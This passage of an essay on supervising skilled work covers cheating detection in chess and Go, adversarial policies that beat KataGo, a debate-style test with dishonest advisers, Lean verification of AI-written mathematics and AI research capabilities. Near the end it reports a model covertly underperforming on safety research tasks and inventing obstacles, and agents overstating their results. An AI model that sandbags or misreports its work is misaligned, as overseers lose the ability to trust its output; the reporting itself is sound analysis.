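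Accusers who do their own analysis make further mistakes. An engine's top move changes as it searches, and Regan warns that a suspicious opponent may count a match if the player's move was on top at any point in the search. The opponent may also pick out the one stretch of a game that happens to match the engine's moves. Vazquez Nuñez describes the opposite mistake in Go, where somebody who checks a suspected game with an engine soon finds the engine's moves so natural that they conclude any good player would have chosen them.

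### Carlsen, Niemann and Kramnik

In September 2022 Carlsen lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament. Two weeks later, in an online game against Niemann, he played one move and resigned. He then said publicly that he thought Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. Niemann had said that he cheated online as a teenager and earlier, but never in person. Chess.com reported that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games.

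The organisers in St. Louis asked Regan to analyse Niemann's recent play. He found it within the expected range for Niemann's rating, according to Time, though he largely endorsed Chess.com's report on the online games. A normal result can't rule out that a player received one or two hints, and Regan did not present his finding as an exoneration. Niemann sued Carlsen and Chess.com, and they settled in August 2023. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that Niemann had cheated in their St. Louis game. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

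Kramnik, who had been accused of cheating in 2006, became the best-known accuser of other players. From 2023 he posted statistics about their online results, including winning streaks, and called Chess.com's weekly Titled Tuesday tournament "Cheating Tuesdays". His targets included the grandmasters Nakamura, Daniel Naroditsky and David Navara. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) sets out his defence that publishing accurate statistics wasn't an accusation, that the nickname was a joke, and that he had offered his data for independent review.

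Experts whom FIDE's Fair Play Commission consulted found Nakamura's streaks normal, and Regan found no evidence of cheating in his or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Long streaks are to be expected when a strong player plays thousands of games against weaker ones. A player who wins 90% of their games has only a 1.5% chance of winning the next 40 in a row, but over 5,000 games they should have about seven streaks at least that long.

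Naroditsky denied cheating. In his last livestream, he said, "If I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions" (Brown, 2026, *Chess federation suspends former world champion*). He died in October 2025, aged 29, from an abnormal heartbeat that a toxicology report attributed to an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission explicitly avoided blaming Kramnik for the death, and Kramnik says there is no factual basis for linking him to it. Navara told FIDE that Kramnik's accusations had given him panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and that he had quickly lost 68 rating points.

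In July 2026 FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended. Its disciplinary commission found him responsible for bullying and unjustified public accusations, among other offences. It did not rule on whether his statistical method worked, because he had not fully disclosed it. Kramnik appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He is also suing FIDE for about $675,000.

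### A suspicion and a hidden phone in Go

Professional Go had its own public dispute in December 2022, after Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jin-seo in the semifinal of the Chunlan Cup, an international tournament. Yang Dingxin, Li's teammate on the Chinese national team, hinted online that Li had used AI. Yang challenged Li to 20 games and promised to retire if the public thought he had wronged Li. Ryu reports in *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* that Yang wanted the games played without bathroom breaks in a room that blocked all signals, and that he gave no clear evidence of cheating.

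The Chinese Weiqi Association (*weiqi* is Chinese for Go) investigated and found no evidence against Li. It banned Yang for six months but let him play in the final of another major tournament, according to Global Times' *AI improving the game Go, while 'ruining' it at the same time* (2023). The twenty-game match Yang proposed couldn't have proved whether Li cheated. It would have shown roughly how well Li played without outside help, but a poor result might only have meant that he had played unusually well against Shin.

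Two years later the association had physical evidence against another player. During a routine check at the national team championship in December 2024, referees caught Qin Siyue, a 19-year-old professional, with a phone, according to Global Times' *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating* (2025). Video and witnesses confirmed that she had hidden it at the venue hours earlier and used an AI program during her game. The association banned her for eight years and revoked her rank. Because of the phone, it did not need to rely on how often her moves matched the program's. Sixth Tone's *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat* (2025) says that 73% of them reportedly did. That is nearly twice Shin Jin-seo's rate in the Korean study, though match rates from different studies are hard to compare.

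### Half the students at an online Go school

Some players cheat even when no title or prize money is at stake. In 2020 Vazquez Nuñez began reviewing students' games for an online Go school, whose league had no prizes and didn't affect anyone's rating. Some students soon submitted better games than their teachers could play, and occasionally both players had chosen the engine's top moves from start to finish. Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half the students used an engine in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually.

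This is one teacher's estimate, and nobody has checked it independently. It rests partly on private confessions and later interviews, which are better evidence than suspicious moves alone, but the students who confessed may not have been typical.

Most of the players who talked about cheating had not planned to do it. They got stuck on a difficult move and looked at an engine that was already running on a second monitor. Others didn't want to look incompetent in front of the school. Some of these used the engine to make sure they never lost more than a certain number of points on a single move, rather than to copy the best move.

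The teachers were reluctant to confront students and at first only hinted at the problem, telling them that their games were "too good to review". In 2018 organisers of an online European team championship had disqualified a player for moves that resembled an engine's, but his team had won an appeal. Vazquez Nuñez believes organisers concluded from the case that punishing anyone was futile.

Cameras seem to have worked much better than threats of punishment. During the pandemic, the more important online Go tournaments required cameras, which a determined cheat could easily have evaded, yet Vazquez Nuñez thinks they stopped almost all cheating. This makes sense if most people cheated out of curiosity or laziness. Hiding a device from a camera takes planning, unlike glancing at a second monitor, and is harder to do without admitting to oneself that it is cheating. But players may also have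 behaved better because those tournaments mattered more, and any cheats who evaded the cameras would be hard to count.

### Why cheats thought the moves were theirs

Vazquez Nuñez was most surprised that the students still regarded the games as their own. Every student who described using an engine claimed to have kept artistic control and to have continued thinking and improving. They saw the engine as a tool for bringing out ability they already had.

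Some of this may have been an excuse, since people who confess to cheating have a reason to play it down. But it is also an easy mistake to make honestly. The student decides when to consult the engine and whether to accept its move, so they remember choosing and can forget that they couldn't find the move themselves.

Counting moves makes the mistake worse, because a student's share of the moves is almost no guide to their share of the result. Suppose a student plays 100 moves and looks up ten. They can truthfully say they chose 90% of the moves themselves. But if those ten were the hardest decisions in the game, and the student would otherwise have lost five points on each, the engine saved them 50 points, far more than the margin in most close games.

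This makes it hard to give credit fairly when the help leaves no trace. Asking people whether they had help will catch some of them, but even people who are trying to be honest will give unreliable answers about how much of the work was theirs. The same problem arises with a school essay or a job applicant's code sample, if the teacher or employer wants to know what the person can do alone. An employer who only wants working code has less reason to care, unless the applicant will later have to fix it without help.

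Using an engine during a game harms training even when nobody is competing for credit. A teacher who reviews an assisted game can't see the mistakes the student would have made, so the lesson covers the wrong things. A student who believes they found the difficult moves also has no reason to practise finding them. Using the engine only to review the game afterwards at least preserves the student's own mistakes. To measure what they have learned, a student could play a few games with the engine off, under a camera if necessary, and compare the results.

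## Checking work that the checker cannot do

A Go teacher with an engine can find the worst mistake in a student's game, even one the teacher would have made too. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so people can sometimes supervise a worker or a machine more skilled than they are. How well this works depends on what checks are available. A clerk who could only subtract could find a wrong entry in a mathematical table, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

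### Four kinds of check

A checker can test some work against fixed rules with little or no understanding of the subject. Anyone who knows how chess pieces move, for example, can confirm a checkmate. For other work, the checker can wait and see the result, as a gunner sees where a shell lands. A second machine or person can also redo the work, so that the checker only has to compare two answers. If none of these is possible, the checker has to be an expert who can read the work and judge it.

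| Kind of check | Human computers | Chess players | Go players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical test | Difference checks, Simpson's rule | Rules for checkmate, tablebases | Counting the final score |
| Observed outcome | Where shells landed | Who won | Who won |
| Second machine or person | Another computer's answer | Another engine | Another engine |
| Expert judgement | An engineer's sense of a plausible result | A grandmaster's opinion | A professional's opinion |

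(A tablebase is a complete list of chess positions with up to seven pieces, with the result of perfect play from each.)

Most ways to check the quality of play in chess and Go apply to whole games. The result shows who won, but not whether the 23rd move was a mistake. To judge a single move from the middle of a game, players have only engines and their own judgment, which is less accurate.

Redoing the work, as Katherine Johnson did for John Glenn, is most useful when the two attempts are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. In an 1834 article about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, the science writer Dionysius Lardner advised giving the same calculation to separate human computers, preferably ones using different methods.

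### Finding one wrong cube

The difference check let human computers test a table without recalculating it. The checker subtracts each entry from the next, then does the same to the results, and keeps going. For a table of cubes, the fourth round of subtraction should give nothing but zeros. Suppose that someone has entered 65 where the table should have 64:

| | Correct table | Table with the error |
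|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512 | 0, 1, 8, 27, 65, 125, 216, 343, 512 |
| First differences | 1, 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169 | 1, 7, 19, 38, 60, 91, 127, 169 |
| Second differences | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42 | 6, 12, 19, 22, 31, 36, 42 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 3, 9, 5, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 |

The fourth differences also show where the error is and how to correct it. An entry that is too large by e adds e, −4e, 6e, −4e and e to five consecutive fourth differences. The largest change, 6e, lines up with the wrong entry, here the fifth of nine. Dividing it by 6 gives the size of the error, so the entry is 1 too high. The checker has done 26 subtractions without cubing any numbers.

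Real tables were harder to check because most entries had to be rounded. Rounding can make each entry wrong by up to half a unit in its last digit. In the worst case, these errors change a fourth difference by ½ × (1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1), or 8 units. A mistake of one unit produces a peak of only 6, so it could pass for rounding, while a mistake of ten units produces a peak of 60, which is too large for rounding to explain.

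The check also misses an error that affects every entry smoothly. A computer who misread the instructions and tabulated n³ + n would write 0, 2, 10, 30, 68 and so on, and the fourth differences would again all be zero, even though the customer had ordered a different table. To catch the mistake, somebody has to know what the table was for and compare a few entries with values from another source.

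### A simple way to beat superhuman Go programs

By 2022, Go players had plenty of evidence from game results that KataGo was far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues report that a program they trained solely to beat KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program was not good at Go in general, but it won by leading KataGo into one particular blunder.

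In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses so many stones that it loses the game. A human player would see the danger by counting the empty points next to the ring. KataGo's network may be miscounting because the group loops back on itself, but nobody has fully explained the mistake.

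Searching further ahead did not protect KataGo, which still lost to the attack when it used ten million visits (roughly, positions examined) per move. One of the researchers, a strong player, also learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

Professionals had probably missed the weakness because exploiting it takes many moves to build a wall around a group that a competent opponent would rescue. They had no reason to practise this for human opponents, and when they studied with KataGo they mostly saw the moves it recommended. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so such positions were rare in its training too.

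Statistics from ordinary games could not have revealed the problem. If an engine wins 3,000 games in a row, one can be 95% confident that its chance of losing the next is below about one in 1,000, but only if the next game is of the same kind. An opponent who has searched for a weakness will choose a very different kind of game.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions from the attack to the program's training, but this only partly fixed the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an attacker retrained against newer versions of KataGo won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After Wu added more positions, another attacker, which used a larger ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version. That version used 65,536 visits per move, 16 times as many as the December version. The researchers also tried a different type of network, but new attacks beat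 it too. They note that a person could easily play all these positions correctly.

Those win rates don't show how often the attack would work against the KataGo that Shin Jin-seo played in July 2026. Go Magic's interview with Wu still lists circular groups among the positions that engines misjudge, so the weakness seems to have shrunk but not disappeared. Each repair made the attack harder, but also showed that one can conclude little from the failure of an old attack.

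### A weak player with dishonest advisers

KataGo's mistakes were unintentional, but an adviser might give bad advice on purpose. *Lying to chess players for alignment* (2023), a post by Zane on the forum LessWrong, proposed using chess to test this, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three players who are stronger still. One adviser is honest, and the other two secretly want the weak player to lose.

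The weak player can't tell which move is best but can make the advisers criticize each other's suggestions. If one says a move loses a knight, the player can ask for the sequence of moves and try it on a spare board. This turns an expert's claim into something a beginner can check. It works much less well when an adviser says a move will leave weak pawns in an ending 30 moves later, because there are too many possible sequences to try.

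A record of good advice wouldn't identify the honest adviser either. A dishonest one can recommend 39 sound moves and lie about the fortieth, when that move decides the game. Volunteers played a few informal games of this kind, far too few to measure how often a weak player can work out whom to trust. The design is still useful because the result of the game eventually shows whether the player was fooled, while someone taking advice on a research programme might wait years to find out.

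### Why supervisors lose the practice they need

Expert judgement depends on experience, and automation can take away the work that provides it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people control industrial plants, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But someone who only watches gets no practice in running the plant, and may be as clumsy as a beginner when they have to take over. Machines also tend to fail in unusual situations, which demand more skill than the old job required.

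Bainbridge thought this could take a generation to become obvious, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and can draw on that experience, which their successors lack. She also pointed out that if a machine makes better decisions than its supervisor, the supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

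Bainbridge's concern that supervisors would lose practice applies mainly to checks that rely on expertise. A checker can verify a table of cubes by subtraction without having practised cubing numbers, so people could still do this long after human computers had disappeared. Chess and Go professionals keep practising because tournaments ban engines and audiences pay to watch players choose every move themselves. People doing instrumental work have no such audience, so their employer may have to pay them to practise a task that the machine already does better.

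### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Much of the worry about AI and deskilling rests on a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. Four centres in Poland began using such a system at the end of 2021. The examination date determined whether doctors used it, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

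The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the system arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after the system arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
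| With AI, after the system arrived | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The margin of error is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Critics objected that something other than lost skill could have caused doctors to miss more adenomas. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to the centres' workload, which rose 74%, from 795 examinations in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Hurried or tired doctors would miss more adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

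The results of the AI-assisted examinations support this objection. If the doctors had merely come to depend on the system, they should have found adenomas about as often with it as they did before it was introduced. They found them slightly less often, in 25.3% of examinations compared with 28.4%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is what one would expect if conditions had become worse for all examinations.

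Three months also seems a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to forget how. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they were used to a box appearing around anything suspicious. Patients would be no better off in the meantime, but attention could recover within days of switching the system off, while a lost skill might take months to relearn.

The study is a good reason to look for deskilling but weak evidence of how much there is. A better test would randomly assign centres to work with or without AI, keep workloads similar, and have all the doctors do some examinations unaided every few months. It would also have to include trainees, because Bainbridge was most concerned about people who had never done the work by hand, and all the doctors in the Polish study had done so.

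### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published more mathematics at once than specialists could read. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote them all. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

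Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe the release in more detail. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. One paper, 199 pages long, shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Another settles whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. (It can't.)

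OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from it. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because readers had had one day to check the papers and some would take a specialist weeks. The papers also depend on each other. The one about solutions in fractions uses two other new results from the release, and four papers cite the one on the zeta function. If, hypothetically, three results each had an independent 95% chance of being right, a theorem that needed all three would have only an 86% chance of having a sound proof.

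The repository included a warning that the papers were at different stages of checking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the theoretical computer science in the release, quotes the repository's statement that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but none of the three withdrawn papers did.

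Some mathematical results need much less checking than a 199-page proof. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a set of perpendicular vectors pointing to corners of a 668-dimensional cube. He announced it in a social media post of 24,000 plus and minus signs. Each vector is a list of 668 signs, and two vectors are perpendicular if their signs agree in exactly half the places. A short program can compare every pair, and whoever runs it doesn't need to know how Claude found the vectors.

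Most results in OpenAI's release can't be checked just by testing the answer. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems, and even a counterexample can be an infinite object that takes a long argument to verify. Most of the other results prove or disprove something about every case at once, so a checker has to follow the proof or have Lean check it.

### What Lean checks

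A theorem formalized in Lean has a statement and a proof that derives it from axioms and earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result they use.

Formal verification can work even when the people doing the checking don't fully understand the proof. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems and asked for help. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean without fully understanding the argument, making only minor corrections and simplifying it along the way. But Scholze knew exactly what he wanted the team to prove, which matters because Lean's kernel can't check whether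 a statement means what its author intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to demonstrate the problem. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The post gives two lines of code that appear to express this, and Lean accepts them as a valid statement. But the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

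Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone writing Fermat's theorem for positive numbers accidentally added the condition a = b. The equation would become 2aⁿ = cⁿ, which has no solutions because 2 is not the nth power of any fraction. A student could prove this in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof, much as the difference check accepts a correct table of n³ + n.

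Some statements are far harder to check than others. Leech and colleagues report that the statement of the zeta function result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. A mathematician who knows Lean could probably read it in minutes. By contrast, Xena describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

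The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. A blogger who discussed the proof had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false. This is reasonable, but a successful proof does not rule out a wrong definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

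Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, and in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. A reader who saw only that such a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

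Running the check can also take more memory than a person's computer has. Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines. His own computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's developers reported one in August 2026 that could have let through a false proof. Still, Xena sees no reason to think that OpenAI's formal proofs will fail any of these tests. Most of the work left is to compare the formal statements with the original problems, and nobody had confirmed that they matched when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

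Google DeepMind warns that people still need to check whether the statements in *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-written formal versions of research papers, are faithful to the originals. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven Lean experts welcome a large effort to formalise mathematics but oppose doing it as fast as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. For example, a faulty definition could get into a shared library, and thousands of later proofs could come to depend on it.

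Mathematicians who formalise their own papers are in a much better position. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor, who works on differential equations, explains how to do this with a commercial AI model. The AI does the long, tedious translation, Lean checks the steps, and the mathematician, who knows best what the theorem should say, checks the statement. OpenAI's papers have no human author who knows what each theorem was supposed to mean, so the reader has to start from the written version of the problem.

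### Asking another AI to review the paper

When a paper has no formal proof, a second AI can at least look for mistakes. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now have a model review their drafts before they post them, and that it sometimes catches serious errors. He compares the results of AI searches for counterexamples in papers posted before August 2026 and in August and September:

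| Worst problem found | 656 papers from before August | 137 papers from August and September |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 61% |
| Clear intention, but a gap in the literal wording | 28% | 22% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1% |

The last row represents 39 older papers and 2 newer ones. Two is a very small number, but the old rate would have produced about eight, so the improvement is probably real. The fall in smaller errors is more convincing because it involves more papers.

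The newer papers may be better because authors had already removed the errors their own AI found. In that case, running a similar model again would mostly confirm that those errors were gone. Errors that both models tend to miss would stay in the paper, and the table would not show them. Lardner's advice about using different methods applies here too. A search for counterexamples also finds only false claims, so it can miss a gap in the proof of a true one.

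Expert readers therefore still have a lot to do, and AI-written proofs can be awkward to read. When OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped prepare a human-written version of one AI result, told The Washington Post that the models' proofs cover the easy parts at length and the hard parts only briefly. A referee looking for errors needs more detail on the hard parts than on the easy ones.

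Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, told a newspaper that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature. She helped organise the Leiden Declaration, an open letter with more than 3,000 signatories that asks researchers to make sure AI-assisted work is verified before they distribute it. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called its maths release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results.

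### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal has no proof to check and no outcome yet, so reviewers have to rely on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. The models had to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

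With only 92 pairs, the 60% score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The best model might be guessing or moderately good, but it is very unlikely to be as good as the experts. In a November rerun, Sarah Wang (2026) found that two newer models scored close to chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it, which could be luck. The reruns suggest that the models had not become better at judging proposals as they became better at proving theorems.

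Letting a model overrule a human reviewer helps only if the model is right in more than half of their disagreements. Suppose the model matches the label 60% of the time, the reviewer matches it 77% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 45% of pairs, and the model will be right in only 31% of those disagreements, so letting it overrule the reviewer would make the choices worse.

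Models do much better when they can measure the results. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could try a method, measure the fault again and keep whatever worked, which nobody can do when choosing between two proposals on paper.

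The expert labels are imperfect too. If people agree with them only 77% of the time, nearly a quarter of the pairs are open to dispute, and some of the labels are probably wrong. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with a mistaken label. There is no sign that any current model has better judgement than the experts, but this test would have trouble identifying one that did.

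### When the machine quietly does worse

So far the difficulty has been finding mistakes in work the machine was trying to do well. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when they were described as capabilities research and about 10% when they were described as safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

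The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. An open refusal would also have been far easier to deal with, because the researcher could have reconsidered the task or given it to somebody else. A researcher who gets a poor result may instead conclude that the idea doesn't work.

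OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and a person reading the output one item at a time would have trouble too. The model failed on about 90% of items under one description and 84% under the other, so a single failure is almost as likely under either. By a standard sample-size calculation, an investigator would need about 490 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

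OpenAI could make the comparison because it had many similar tasks and a way to grade them. A research group that asks a model to explore one new idea has neither. The group could describe the purpose differently and ask again, or give the idea to an unrelated model. If either attempt succeeded, it would show that the first failure was avoidable. If every attempt failed, the group still wouldn't know whether the idea was bad, the task was too hard, or the models had held back.

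## What the three cases predict for mathematics and other research

In 2026 AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the most famous one in the subject. Professional chess survived being surpassed by machines, but human computing did not. Whether mathematics follows chess or human computing depends mostly on who pays mathematicians and for what, and on whether mathematicians can find work that AI can't yet do.

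### From dots on a page to the Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about arrangements of points in a plane. In July Anthropic's Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about reversing polynomial functions. OpenAI published ten more results in August. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It released 722 manuscripts in October.

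On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had posted the 668-dimensional vectors, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the prime numbers have real part 1/2, a far stronger claim than October's bound of 7/8. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, and it passed the next day. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the checks also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly.

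Nobody can yet explain the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). Meanwhile, mathematicians are working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to colleagues months earlier.

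Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems by the end of the year.

Companies rarely announce their failures, so famous theorems are a poor guide to how AI does on ordinary research. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a fairer test, First Proof. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but never posted online, and experts marked the answers of four AI systems built on models publicly available in May. At least one system gave an essentially correct answer to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

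### AI's record in AI research

AI had a more mixed record in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

In November OpenAI published figures on individual tasks that researchers had given its agents. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The trend is hard to interpret because researchers chose which tasks to hand over. If they handed over harder tasks in October than in March, the agents improved by more than the figures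 show.

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a harder task, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores don't measure invention.

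Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, a very small sample, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Epoch also tried AI on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

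These results seem to conflict with a November report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, but both can be true. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report's main estimate, that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. An agent that can't invent a good training method can still speed up a laboratory by running the experiments its researchers think of, much as Langley's human computers sped up the engineers.

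### Häggström's argument

Häggström, the mathematician and chess master, asked in August whether mathematicians can take comfort from chess. His argument has four premises:

1. Chess survived superhuman engines because players and fans want people to play it.
2. Society pays for mathematics mainly because engineers, scientists and economists use it.
3. Those users don't much care whether a person or a machine did the mathematics.
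4. AI will do better mathematics than people, at a lower cost.

If all four are true, society will have little reason to keep paying for human mathematics, however well chess has done.

The audiences for human chess and for engine tournaments support the first premise well. The fourth premise is much stronger now than in August, when Häggström wrote that mathematics was only on the verge of superhuman AI. Cost is less certain, because we can't infer what the Riemann hypothesis cost from the few hundred dollars spent on a First Proof problem.

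The second premise is the easiest to dispute, since governments also fund pure mathematics with no obvious use. Häggström answers that this funding would shrink to almost nothing if mathematics as a whole were not so useful. That is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it. Universities also pay mathematicians to teach, which he mentions only in passing.

The third premise is true of a finished result. Someone crossing a bridge wants it to stay up and does not care who solved the equations. The premise is less clearly true of the earlier work, when an engineer wants to talk to somebody who understands both the equations and the bridge. An AI could fill that role too, but the engineer may want a person who will take responsibility for the answer.

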